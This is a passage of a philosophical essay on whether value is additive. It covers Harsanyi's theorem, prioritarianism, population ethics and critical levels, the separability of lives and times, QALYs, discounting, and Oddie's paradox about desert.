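- an even chance that Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or that Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Since the gambles are equally good for each of them, they are equally good overall. Their expected utilities must therefore be equal, and since M is 0 when both get coconuts,

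M(apple, strawberry) = M(apple, coconut) + M(coconut, strawberry).

Next, suppose Bob is certain to get a coconut. Only Ann's prospects can vary, so the overall ranking must match hers. If an apple is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, then M(apple, coconut) is 0.6 times M(banana, coconut). In general, the first term on the right is Ann's utility multiplied by a fixed weight, and the second is Bob's utility multiplied by another. We can build these weights into the units of their scales, which leaves the sum of their utilities.

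The proof assumes that any result for Ann can occur with any result for Bob. Harsanyi didn't state this assumption. Later proofs don't need it, but without it the weights may not be unique.

Finally, suppose the outcomes are distributions of wellbeing. One distribution is better for Ann than another exactly when she has more wellbeing in it, so her utility depends only on her own wellbeing. Overall value is therefore u₁(w₁) + … + uₙ(wₙ), so the ordering is strongly separable. Broome considers this by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism.

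The choice between the fruit gambles has the same form as the choice between G and H. Anyone who prefers G must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises, or deny that G and H are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob.

### Separability in two directions

Expected utility is already a sum over the possible states of the world, so Harsanyi may seem to have assumed addition in order to derive it. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, show that much weaker assumptions are enough. They write a prospect as a table with a row for each person and a column for each state. Option H looks like this:

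| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 |

One condition concerns rows. If two prospects differ only in Ann's row, the overall ranking must follow a fixed ranking of her rows. The other applies the same rule to columns. If two prospects differ only in what happens on heads, the overall ranking must follow a fixed ranking of distributions for heads. Neither condition involves probabilities or sums. The theorem also requires that the ranking is continuous and that raising the number in any cell makes a prospect better.

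Each row crosses each column in exactly one cell, so Gorman's theorem applies, as it did to Keeney's grid of features and years. Ann's row overlaps the heads column in the cell for Ann on heads. Their symmetric difference consists of Ann on tails and Bob on heads, so the trade-off between those two cells cannot depend on the other two. Repeating the argument shows that every set of cells is separable, and Debreu's theorem then gives a sum with one term for each cell. Mongin and Pivato allow some conceivable tables to be impossible, as long as the possible ones form a set that is connected in certain ways.

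If the ranking of distributions is also the same in every state, and the same distributions are possible in each, the value takes the form

Σⱼ pⱼ [u₁(x₁ⱼ) + … + uₙ(xₙⱼ)],

where xᵢⱼ is the level of person i in state j. The weights pⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities. Expected utility, which Harsanyi assumed, is now a conclusion.

The result can also be a reason to doubt the premises, because it implies that Ann, Bob and the overall ranking must all use the same probabilities. This is hard to accept if the rows reflect what people prefer, because people often disagree about what is likely. Mongin and Pivato leave open whether this is an impossibility or only a severe restriction. The implication is less troubling if the rows reflect what is better for each person, since we could then use whatever probabilities the evidence supports. One way to avoid it is to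 let the overall ranking of distributions vary from state to state. Switching to a looser theory of risk does not avoid it, because most such theories still satisfy the condition on columns.

### Which premise to reject

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise in 1967. Suppose that only one of two people, Ann or Bob, can receive a treatment, and that the one who gets it will have a wellbeing of 1 and the other 0. We can give it to Ann, or toss a coin and give it to Ann on heads and Bob on tails. On heads, Ann gets the treatment under either option. On tails, the outcome is (1, 0) under the first option and (0, 1) under the second, and these are equally good by impartiality. So expected utility theory implies that the two options are equally good. But tossing the coin seems better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

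Diamond's judgement also violates Mongin and Pivato's condition on columns, whereas the preference for G over H violates their condition on rows. Both seem to express a concern for equality, but Diamond's example is about equal chances and Broome's is about equal results.

Broome describes two prioritarian theories that each give up a premise. One, David McCarthy's, accepts Diamond's objection and applies priority to people's prospects. If we take the square root of each person's expected wellbeing, the coin toss scores √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41, while giving the treatment to Ann scores 1. But this method can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. If the treatment would bring Ann to 1.1 when given to her directly, but would bring the winner of a toss only to 1, then tossing leads to a worse outcome whichever way the coin lands. Tossing still scores 1.41, while treating Ann directly scores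 only √1.1 ≈ 1.05.

Wlodek Rabinowicz instead gives up the principle of personal good for prospects. Suppose that Ann can have either a wellbeing level of 4 for certain or an even chance of 10 or 0, that nobody else is affected, and that risk to her wellbeing is not bad for her in itself. The gamble is then better for her, since its expected level is 5. But the expected square root of her wellbeing is only 1.58 for the gamble, compared with 2 for the certain option. The theory therefore implies that the gamble is worse overall even though it is better for the only person affected, which seems hard to justify to Ann.

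Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, favour egalitarianism because they think it better respects both the unity of a person's life and the separateness of different people's lives. Fairness matters when we weigh a gain to Ann against a loss to Bob, but not when we weigh a possible gain to Ann against a possible loss to Ann. Broome accepts that this intuition has some force, but complains that an influential 2009 paper of theirs appears to affirm all three of Harsanyi's premises while denying his conclusion. The complaint seems justified, because an example in which fairness matters is evidence that one of the premises is false but doesn't show which. Broome's own book explores a way to keep all three, by counting unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it.

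### What are we adding up?

Harsanyi's theorem implies that we should add up people's utilities. He thought this proved utilitarianism, but utility may not be a linear function of wellbeing. If each person's utility is 2w + 3, where w is their wellbeing, adding up utilities ranks distributions as utilitarianism does. If it is √w, we get prioritarianism.

The theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. With square roots, an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good for Ann as 2.5 for certain, and the distribution (10, 0) is as good as (2.5, 2.5). Risk and inequality reduce value by the same amount because the same curve determines both reductions. Broome finds this surprising, since fairness is relevant to inequality but not to a risk that one person faces alone.

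To reach utilitarianism, we need what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it offers more expected wellbeing. He finds it unattractive at first sight. If the goodness of Ann's day were the number of hours she spent on philosophy, the hypothesis would imply that one hour for certain is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. Kenneth Arrow had seen by 1951 that nothing makes a utility scale the right measure of wellbeing, since we could replace the scale with its square and say that people maximise the expected square root of the new numbers. Harsanyi replied that utility by definition expresses how important things are to a person. Broome dismisses this reply as a confusion about the word "utility".

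Broome offers a better defence. Perhaps to say that one benefit is larger than another just means that it counts for more when we weigh them against each other. Utility measures how much benefits count when we weigh a person's possible gains against her possible losses and, by Harsanyi's theorem, when we weigh one person's gains against another's losses. If the same numbers apply in both cases, they are a natural measure of wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest another argument. Given impartiality, the theorem implies that the same attitude to risk must be built into everyone's wellbeing, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary choice.

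This threatens prioritarianism. If the size of a benefit is how much it counts, equal benefits cannot count for more when they go to worse-off people. Prioritarians therefore need another way to measure wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several, most of which assume too much:

- We can ask how many people would need to get a small benefit to match a large benefit to one person, but this assumes that value adds up across people.
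- We can measure other goods in units of pleasure, but this assumes that different goods contribute independently to a life.
- We can count the smallest differences in pleasure that someone can notice, but then a more sensitive person gains more wellbeing from the same rise in income.

The most general method is to rank changes as well as levels, as Dyer and Sarin did for value functions. Adler uses comparisons like these and comparisons of lotteries, and links them with a "Bernoulli axiom". Given this axiom, a prioritarian who keeps expected utility must reject the principle of personal good for prospects. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list Adler among those who reject that principle.

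Wellbeing may also have no definite amounts until we choose a measure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow an analogy from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could mean twice the volume, the height or the area of a side. If wellbeing is like this, we could adopt Bernoulli's hypothesis as a convention, and utilitarianism would be true partly because of how we decided to measure it. The ranking of distributions would still be strongly separable under Harsanyi's premises, whichever convention we chose.

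### Adding new people

So far, we have assumed that the same people exist in every outcome. If the number of people can change, we can add "never exists" to the possible levels of each person's attribute. Separability then requires that other people's wellbeing not affect whether it is better for a child to exist at level 6 or never exist.

The view that we should maximise average wellbeing violates this condition. With a fixed number of people, it ranks outcomes in the same way as the total, so the two views differ only when the number changes. Suppose 100 billion people have died and 8 billion are alive, with an average wellbeing of 5. If the dead had an average of 4, the overall average is about 4.1, and adding a child with a wellbeing of 6 would raise it. If the dead had an average of 7, the overall average is about 6.9, and adding the same child would lower it. It seems absurd that we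 should have to study the lives of the ancient Egyptians before deciding whether to have children. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984.

If we rule out all such dependence, not much is left. Full separability, together with completeness, impartiality, continuity and the principle that more wellbeing for anyone is better, implies that the value of a population is

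Σ [f(wᵢ) − f(c)], summing over everyone who ever lives.

The critical level, c, is the level of wellbeing at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. If f(w) = w and c is the level of a life that is neutral for the person living it, the result is total utilitarianism.

Someone attracted to averages could try to avoid the problem of the Egyptians without accepting this formula. *The Sum of Averages* (2023) proposes averaging wellbeing at each time and then adding up the averages over all future times. It argues that, to many people, the number of future people doesn't seem important as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and humanity continues. The long dead then no longer matter, but people alive elsewhere at the same time still do, including any on distant planets. Another problem is that the sum can rise just because someone is born later, even if nobody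 is better off. Suppose that one generation has two people at 10 and 6, and the next has two at 4 and 2. The averages are 8 and 3, for a sum of 11. If the person at 6 had been born in the later generation instead, with the same wellbeing, the averages would be 10 and 4, for a sum of 14.

The choice between averages and totals may matter less in practice if most people are beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that with a large enough unaffected population, average utilitarianism agrees with an additive view that has a critical level, and various egalitarian views agree with prioritarianism. For averages, the reason is simple. If N unaffected people have an average of m, adding k people with a total wellbeing of W changes the average by

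(W − km)/(N + k).

When N is much larger than k, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking follows W − km, which we get by subtracting m from each new person's wellbeing and adding up the results. But m is the average wellbeing of the unaffected population, so we would still need to know how well the Egyptians lived.

The best reply to the separability argument is that its conclusion may be harder to accept than the claim that the wellbeing of ancient Egyptians is relevant. If c is the level of a neutral life, then any finite population with excellent lives is worse than some larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Raising c above that level creates a different problem. Suppose a neutral life is at 0, c is 2, and f(w) = w. Adding 100 people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, then contributes −100.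 Adding one person in torment at −50 contributes −52, so it would be better to add the tormented person.

Broome describes an ordering that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If t people all live at level q, the value is qt/(t + 1). For 99 people at level 10, this is 9.9. A larger population at a slightly lower level can be better, since 1,000 people at 9.95 score about 9.94. But a population at level 9 always scores below 9, however large it is. Broome recommends orderings of this shape to philosophers struggling with population ethics. No fully separable view could give this result. If adding a life at level 9 always makes the world better, a separable view must give each such life the same positive value, so enough of them would outweigh the 99 people at level 10.

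A drawback of Broome's ordering is that the importance of adding people depends on how many there already are. If we count everyone who has ever lived, the number of ancient Egyptians becomes relevant again. Someone who accepts this can reply to the Egyptology objection that a fact can be relevant even if we can't easily find it out. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about research, but it doesn't address the original intuition that, even if we knew everything about ancient Egypt, it would be strange for those facts to determine whether a happy child's life makes the world better.

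## Can the value of a life or a history be added up over time?

Wellbeing is spread over times as well as people. We can record the history of a population in a table with a row for each person and a column for each year. Each cell contains the person's wellbeing in that year, or a dash if the person is not alive then.

Such a table raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the value of Ann's life, a single row, is the sum of her wellbeing in each year. The second is about the whole table, and asks whether each year of history has a value of its own and whether these values together determine how good the history is. Broome tentatively accepts that the value of a life is the sum of its years, but he rejects the corresponding view of histories.

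### Valuing a history by years or by lives

Times are separable, as Broome, in *The value of living longer*, defines the term, if the value of a history has the form

V = F(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ),

where each vₜ depends only on the entries in the column for year t, and F rises with each vₜ. We could then score a year from a snapshot of who is alive and how well off they are, without looking at any other year.

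This is only weak separability, with each year as a block. F could be v₁v₂ + v₃, with all scores positive, which would make the trade-off between years 2 and 3 depend on year 1. A sum requires strong separability, which includes the weak condition, so an objection to the weak condition also counts against adding up the years, whatever weights we give them.

Broome distinguishes the separability of wellbeing from the separability of consumption, which he considers obviously false. The benefit of a tetanus injection depends on when you had the last one, and the benefit of a book depends on your education. Wellbeing can still be separable, because the entries in the table already reflect how much good the injection or the book does.

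Lives are separable if we can first value each person's life as a whole, without looking at anyone else's, and these values then determine the value of the history. The principle of personal good implies that lives are separable.

If the same people are alive throughout the period, Mongin and Pivato's result about people and states of the world also applies to people and years. Given their other assumptions, if both times and lives are separable, the value of the history must be a sum with one term for each person in each year. Anyone who rejects such a sum therefore has to give up the separability of times or of lives, and Broome gives up the separability of times.

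### What a snapshot leaves out

Broome's main example compares two histories in which two people are alive at every moment, all with the same wellbeing, w. People live for two years in one history and four in the other. Here is a simple version covering four years:

| | Short lives | Long lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | w, w, –, – | w, w, w, w |
| Bob | w, w, –, – | w, w, w, w |
| Cat | –, –, w, w | –, –, –, – |
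| Dan | –, –, w, w | –, –, –, – |

Births and deaths happen at midnight, so exactly two people are alive at every moment. If it doesn't matter who the two people are, each year is equally good in both histories. Separability of times then implies the histories are equally good. But Broome thinks most people would say the history with long lives is better.

The example simplifies what happens as countries develop and people begin to live longer. In reality, death rates fall decades before birth rates do, so the population grows. Broome keeps the population constant to isolate the value of longer lives.

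A snapshot of year 3 doesn't show who was alive in year 2, so it can't reflect a preference for extending a life over starting a new one. If Ann survives into years 3 and 4 and nothing else changes, the snapshots of those years show more wellbeing, which is one benefit of living longer. But they show the same increase if Ann dies and Cat is born instead.

Snapshots can also miss inequality. In a 2020 seminar, *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome compared two histories in which each person lives for two years and a new person is born every year:

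| Born in | Unequal lifetimes | Equal lifetimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Year 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Year 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Year 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |

If the pattern continues in both directions, every year of both histories has one person at level 1 and one at level 2. But lifetime totals alternate between 2 and 4 in one history and are always 3 in the other. Someone who cares about equality between whole lives will prefer the history with equal lifetime totals, and so must deny that times are separable.

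Prioritarians who apply their formula to lifetime wellbeing must also deny that value is separable over time. If f is the square root, two lives with lifetime wellbeing of 2 and 4 are together worth √2 + √4 ≈ 3.41, while two lives with 3 each are worth 2√3 ≈ 3.46. Prioritarians could restore separability by applying f to each year's wellbeing instead, but the two histories would then be equally good.

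Valuing a history by lives, by contrast, leaves out inequality between people at a given time. In the history with equal lifetimes, the young are always worse off than the old. Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, notes that some people think this inequality is bad, although everyone has the same kind of life. They must either reject the separability of lives or find some way to count the inequality as part of how well each life goes. Ignoring this inequality seems less serious than ignoring inequality between lifetimes, since everyone in this history takes a turn at being young and at being old.

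### Accepting the verdicts

Broome uses "separatism" for the view that times are separable and that longevity has no value beyond the wellbeing in the extra years. Its simplest form is complete utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing in every cell of the table. A complete utilitarian doesn't care how this wellbeing is divided among lives, so she would see no loss if one person died and another immediately took her place with the same wellbeing.

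Broome describes separatism as an extreme version of Derek Parfit's view that personal identity does not matter. He accepts that philosophical arguments might support separatism, but rejects it as implausible. Others try to keep times separable and still account for the value of longevity by assigning it to particular years.

MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, accepts the separatist verdict about longer lives. He grants that most of us want to live for a very long time, but he sees no reason to think that a society is better if the same amount of life is divided among fewer people who live longer. He concludes that countries like the United States and Britain are not justified in spending health care resources on extending the normal lifespan.

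MacLean's position is more plausible than it may first appear. In the history with long lives, Ann and Bob gain two years each, but Cat and Dan lose their whole lives. Our preference for that history may come from imagining ourselves as Ann, who already exists and wants to go on living. When we compare two possible populations in the distant future, nobody is in Ann's position yet. Replacing a living person with a new one is a harder case for separatists, because the living person loses the rest of her life. Whether her loss outweighs the new person's gain depends on how much good it does to create a life.

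### Is a life the sum of its years?

Someone can value longevity and still add up the years within a life, because each row shows how long the person lived. The philosopher David Velleman argues against this kind of addition too, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He imagines a life that goes from a deprived childhood and a difficult youth to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. Another life has equally good and bad periods in the opposite order. The totals are equal, but he thinks most people would consider the improving life better.

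An opponent might suspect that we don't really think the totals are equal, perhaps because we assume that success and misery are more intense in maturity. Velleman replies that people wouldn't give this reason. They would say that, other things being equal, a life that improves is better than one that gets worse. He adds that if the value of a life were a sum, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value the life could end up with. We don't think this way when we read the first chapters of a biography, even though we know how well the child was doing.

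A preference for improvement doesn't by itself rule out an additive value function, because the function can have different subvalues for different times. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015) quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life has levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in successive twenty-year periods, and another has the same levels in reverse. If we multiply the levels by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the improving life scores 950 and the declining one 550. The philosopher Michael Slote had similarly proposed that goods count for more when they come late in life.

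Other reasons for preferring improvement do violate strong separability. Suppose that decline is bad in itself, so the value of a life is the sum of its levels minus half of every fall from one period to the next. Here are two ways of starting a life, each with two possible endings:

| | Old age at 12 | Old age at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Youth at 4, middle age at 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Youth at 7, middle age at 8 | 27 | 11 |

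A better middle age is worth a worse youth if old age is equally good, but not if the decline afterwards is steeper. No weights on the three periods can reproduce this ranking.

Velleman goes further and claims that no formula applied to levels of wellbeing can give the value of a life, even if it takes their order into account. After years of failure, a politician might win high office, or win the lottery and retire. Either could leave him equally well off from then on, but the election would reward his efforts, while the lottery would make them irrelevant. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage could lead to a happy marriage with the same person, or to a divorce and a happy marriage with someone else. Velleman thinks the early years do less damage to a life if they are the foundation of later happiness.

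Velleman also tests Slote's explanation. Suppose a politician knows only that he will have ten successful years, and must choose whether to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician wouldn't care. If so, timing matters only because of how events are connected. The yearly levels then leave out something that matters in a life, and two lives with identical yearly levels can differ in value.

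Velleman compares a person's wellbeing at a moment to their financial wellbeing. We judge how well off people are financially without considering how their money interacts with their health, so we can't get their overall wellbeing by adding a financial score to a health score. He thinks we also judge wellbeing at a moment without considering how that moment interacts with the rest of the life, so we can't get the wellbeing of a whole life by adding up its moments.

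Velleman applies a related argument to animals. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as existing over time, so it can't care about sequences of moments. He concludes that its good and bad moments don't add up to anything, and that one sequence of moments can't be better for a cow than another. This implies that a week of pain is no worse for a cow than an hour of pain followed by a comfortable week, which is hard to believe.

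### The best defence of adding

Dorsey agrees with Velleman that connections between events matter, but denies that they rule out addition. He first argues that an upward slope has no value of its own. Suppose two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. One machine gradually increases the pleasure and the other reduces it, but the total is the same. Dorsey can't see how the order could matter. He also compares the football player John Riggins, whose career peaked in his thirties, with Jack McKeon, a baseball manager who had his greatest success in his seventies. Both had excellent careers, and Dorsey sees no reason to think McKeon's life was better because his peak came later. He thinks an upward slope is usually just a sign that someone's projects succeeded.

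Dorsey then argues that these connections can affect how good a moment is. Suppose someone wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, an award for the best player in college football. The moment would be better for a player who had worked towards it for years. If so, the value of the moment already includes its connection with the past, and we can add up the moments without leaving anything out. Dorsey thinks this view and Velleman's can rank all lives the same way, so we can't use our preference for improving lives to decide between them.

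This seems right, but it makes addition less useful. A year's score depends on how the year is connected to the rest of the life, so the scores can't vary independently of each other in the way Debreu's theorem requires. Cullity (2005) raises a related worry in a review of Broome's *Weighing Lives*. Nelson Mandela was badly off in prison on Robben Island, but his life was better because he triumphed over this adversity. It is hard to believe that prison was therefore good for him at the time. Cullity suspects that anyone who claims it was is valuing the whole life first and then distributing the result among the years. Dorsey could avoid this claim by assigning most of the extra value to Mandela's later success.

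Other defenders of addition are stricter. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, argue that the value of a life depends only on the value of each moment. On this kind of theory, the order of good and bad episodes doesn't affect the life's value. A more recent chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, allows the story of a life to matter only when it affects the person's experience.

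Broome (1992) argues for adding by applying Harsanyi's reasoning to times instead of people. Suppose Ann has two options. The first gives her an even chance of two good years or two bad years. The second gives her an even chance of a good year followed by a bad one or a bad year followed by a good one. Each year has the same chance of being good under both options. If prospects that are equally good for Ann at every time are equally good for her overall, she should be indifferent between the two, and Harsanyi's proof leads to a sum over times. But anyone who thinks that good and bad years affect each other's importance will deny that premise.

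### Lifetime totals in health policy

Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying each year of life by a health score, from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health, and adding up the results. Three years at a score of 0.5 therefore count as 1.5 QALYs. Some philosophers and health researchers think health services should give priority to people who have the fewest QALYs over their whole lives.

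In *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism*, Herlitz objects that people with equal totals may not be equally badly off. He describes three people who live to 80 with a mental illness that improves with age in one case, stays the same in another and gets worse in the third. Each has 55 QALYs, so lifetime QALY prioritarianism would give a benefit of the same size the same priority for all three. Herlitz thinks the person whose health declines is the worst off, and he cites surveys in which people prefer their health to improve over time. As in Temkin's example, however, an additive function could fit this ranking by giving later years more weight.

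Herlitz also compares two people with 35 QALYs each, one of whom dies at 40 and the other at 80. He finds it absurd to treat them as equally badly off, since one has forty more years to pursue a passion, see children grow up, and love and be loved. But the example doesn't refute separability either, because a sum over years can still rank the longer life higher. If each person's health is constant, the yearly scores are 0.875 for the shorter life and 0.4375 for the longer one. Adding the square roots of the yearly scores gives totals of about 37 and 53.

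The example may instead show that the scores are wrong. One way to set them is to ask people how many years of life they would give up for perfect health. A score of 0.4375 then means that 80 years in that state are as good as 35 healthy ones. People who give that answer have already taken the extra years into account. If they thought only about health and forgot about children and love, we should measure more than health, but we could still add up the results.

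### Discounting

Economists usually give less weight to later times. Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that two conditions together determine the form of these weights: strong separability and stationarity. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be a person's levels of pleasure on successive days. By Debreu's theorem, strong separability gives the value function

v₁(p₁) + v₂(p₂) + v₃(p₃) + …

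Preferences are stationary if delaying two such streams by a day, and putting the same level p₀ in front of both, never changes their ranking. A delayed stream has the value

v₁(p₀) + v₂(p₁) + v₃(p₂) + …

The first term is the same for both streams, so it cancels. The remaining sum must rank streams in the same way as the original one. Since additive value functions are unique up to a common unit and separate zeros, we can choose the zeros so that v₂ = δv₁, v₃ = δv₂ and so on, with the same positive number δ each time. The value of a stream is therefore

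v₁(p₁) + δv₁(p₂) + δ²v₁(p₃) + …

This is exponential discounting. If δ is ½, pleasure tomorrow counts half as much as pleasure today, and pleasure the day after counts a quarter as much. If value is proportional to pleasure, the streams 1, 2, …, 9 and 9, 8, …, 1 are equally good when δ is 1. The declining stream is better when δ is less than 1, and the improving one is better when δ is more than 1.

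If preferences are separable but not stationary, the weights on different times can follow other patterns. Suppose someone prefers 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, but prefers 11 units in five days to 10 in four. A weighted sum can fit these preferences if the weights fall steeply at first and then level off. But if the person still weighs delays in the same way four days later, they will prefer 10 units immediately to 11 the next day, reversing their earlier preference. People often show this inconsistency when they plan to study tomorrow but watch television today. Someone who likes wine only now and then violates both separability and stationarity, because whether they want a glass today depends on whether they had one yesterday.

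When economists discount the value of future years for a whole population, they multiply the value of each year by a discount factor. Broome points out that this presupposes separable times, because there is nothing to multiply unless each year has a value of its own. The standard method also assumes a particular way of valuing populations. Suppose that N people are alive at time t, each consuming an amount x, and that the value of a history is

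V = ∫ δ(t) N(t) v(x(t)) dt,

where v(x) is the wellbeing each person gets and δ(t) is the discount factor. If we divide one more unit of goods equally, each person gets 1/N of it, so the value added is δ × N × v′(x)/N = δv′(x). This falls over time at the rate

ρ + ηg,

where ρ is the rate at which δ falls, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the benefit of extra goods declines as people get richer. Economists call this the Ramsey formula. If ρ is 1%, η is 1.5 and g is 2%, the discount rate for goods is 4% a year.

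The number of people cancels out of the discount rate, but not out of V. If wellbeing itself is not discounted, so that δ is always 1, V is the total wellbeing of everyone at every time, as in complete utilitarianism. With or without a discount factor, two people who live for two years each, one after the other, count the same as one person who lives for all four. Broome hasn't proved that the Ramsey formula requires this value function, but he is fairly sure that no significantly different one leads to the formula.

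We could avoid the need for separable times by discounting whole lives according to when people live. But suppose a frozen embryo could develop now or in a century, the resulting person would be equally well off either way, and nobody else would be affected. Discounting implies that the later life is worse, although it is worse for nobody. Broome doubts that this would persuade someone who favours discounting. He thinks a bigger problem is that past lives must count for more than present ones if the weights are the same whatever the date of evaluation. Defenders of discounting avoid this by letting the weights depend on that date, but then the value of the same history changes as time passes.

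### Counting each life once

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome proposes a formula that adds up wellbeing within lives and then across them, without making times separable. Let gₚₜ be the wellbeing of person p at time t, with zero as the level at which it is neither better nor worse for the person to go on living. The value of a history is then

V = Σₚ (Σₜ gₚₜ − c),

where c is the critical level for adding a person, as in the last section. Cullity reports that Broome is less committed to adding up wellbeing within a life than across lives, and calls it only a "default theory".

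The two histories with short and long lives both contain 8w of wellbeing. The one with short lives has four people and scores 8w − 4c, while the one with long lives has two and scores 8w − 2c, so long lives are better by 2c if c is positive. The formula is a sum, but not a sum of values for each year, because it subtracts c once for each life. We can't tell from a snapshot of year 3 whether we already subtracted c for Ann in year 1.

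If c is zero, the histories are again equally good, so total utilitarians who add up the years within each life must accept the separatist verdict. The formula gives no weight to equality between lifetimes, whatever the value of c.

Broome thinks the critical level c is vague, which leads to another difficulty. Compare four people with lifetime wellbeing of 10, 10, 5 and 5 with three people at 10, 10 and 1. The larger population seems clearly better. If c is 0, it scores 30 against 21, but if c is 10, it scores −10 against −9. If c could be anything from 0 to 10, the formula implies that neither population is better. Broome looks for a narrower range, but admits that any choice will have some counterintuitive results.

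Subtracting c once for each life also requires us to know where one life ends and another begins. Thornley argues in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that such questions give us reason to reject views of this kind and accept total utilitarianism. Suppose someone permanently loses all her memories at 40 and develops a completely different character. We subtract c once if we count her as one person and twice if we count her as two. A total utilitarian who adds up the years doesn't have to decide, but can't give any extra value to someone living to 80 instead of being replaced at 40.

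## Can a finer description of the attributes always restore additivity?

Some failures of independence disappear when we describe the outcomes differently. For the job seeker, the value of a shorter commute depended on the number of office days, but value became additive once we replaced those two attributes with hours of travel a week. If every failure could be fixed this way, people who reject additive value functions would just be using the wrong list of attributes.

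Schwarz defends roughly this view in *Is value additive?*. He enjoys cycling and music, but he dislikes listening to music while cycling because he can't concentrate on either. So he must also care about concentration, and a list of attributes that mentions only cycling and music is incomplete.

### Desert as an attribute

Schwarz's other example is a view often attributed to Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Brown illustrates it with these values:

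| | Happy | Unhappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 if the person is virtuous and subtracts 2 if she is vicious, so it is not preferentially independent of virtue. Schwarz's explanation is that it also matters whether people get what they deserve. Virtuous people deserve to be happy and vicious people deserve to be unhappy. If the two attributes are virtue and desert, the same numbers form a sum in which virtue contributes 4 and getting what one deserves contributes 2:

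| | Gets what she deserves | Does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtuous | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Vicious | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Schwarz turns this into a general rule. If replacing one level of an attribute with another improves some outcomes and worsens others, we haven't found all the relevant attributes and should keep looking. He calls additivity a "regulative" constraint, meaning it guides our choice of attributes and is not a claim that examples like Kant's could refute.

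### Lists that rule nothing out

If no example can refute additivity, we may learn nothing about value from it. Schwarz admits that, if all else fails, we can treat the complete outcome as a single attribute, which makes additivity compatible with any values. He replies that most value systems aren't like this, since good things are usually good because they have particular good features.

But a list can become trivial even when it still has several attributes. Schwarz describes desert as another value, which suggests that happiness should stay on the list. If we list virtue, happiness and desert, only four of the eight combinations are possible, because any two of the attributes determine the third. To test whether the trade-off between virtue and happiness depends on desert, we would have to make the same comparison twice, changing only desert. We can't, because a person who gets what she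 deserves is either virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy, while a person who doesn't is either virtuous and unhappy or vicious and happy. So no ranking of the four outcomes can fail the test.

For example, suppose someone thinks that virtue combined with happiness is worth 1 and that the other three outcomes are worth nothing. We can represent this as a sum by letting virtue, happiness and desert contribute ½ each and subtracting ½ from every total. The happy, virtuous person scores 1½ − ½ = 1. In each of the other outcomes exactly one attribute is present, so the score is ½ − ½ = 0. The totals are correct, but the sum gives virtue a fixed contribution of ½, even though on this view virtue has no value without happiness.

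Listing desert alongside the other two attributes has only moved the dependence from the ranking into the facts about which outcomes are possible. Debreu's theorem no longer applies, because it requires every combination of attribute levels to be possible.

### Oddie's paradox

The philosopher Graham Oddie showed in 2001 that a careless version of additivity is worse than trivial. Brown gives an account of the paradox. Suppose that for any two facts, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values. Let a, b and c be the values of a person's being virtuous, being happy and getting what she deserves. The outcome in which she is virtuous and happy is also the one in which she is virtuous and gets what she deserves, and the one in which she is happy and gets what she deserves. So

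a + b = a + c = b + c,

and the three facts are equally valuable. The outcomes in which she doesn't get what she deserves produce similar equations, which imply that being vicious, being unhappy and not getting what one deserves have this same value. All four outcomes are then equally good. There is an even shorter proof. Being happy and happy is just being happy, so the value of being happy must be twice itself, which makes it zero. The same goes for every other fact, so nothing is better than anything else.

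Oddie's solution is to add up values only within a "basis", a list of at least two attributes whose levels combine freely and together pick out every outcome. Value counts as additive if it is a sum on at least one basis. The Kantian example has three bases: virtue and happiness, virtue and desert, and happiness and desert. Value is a sum only on virtue and desert. With happiness and desert as the attributes, getting what she deserves improves an outcome if she is happy (6 against 0) but makes it worse if she is unhappy (2 against 4).

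This rule forbids listing all three attributes at once, so additivity again excludes some views, including the view that only virtue combined with happiness has any value. If value is a sum over two yes-or-no attributes, the outcomes with both attributes and with neither must have the same total value as the two outcomes with exactly one. On this view, the first total is 1 and the second is 0.

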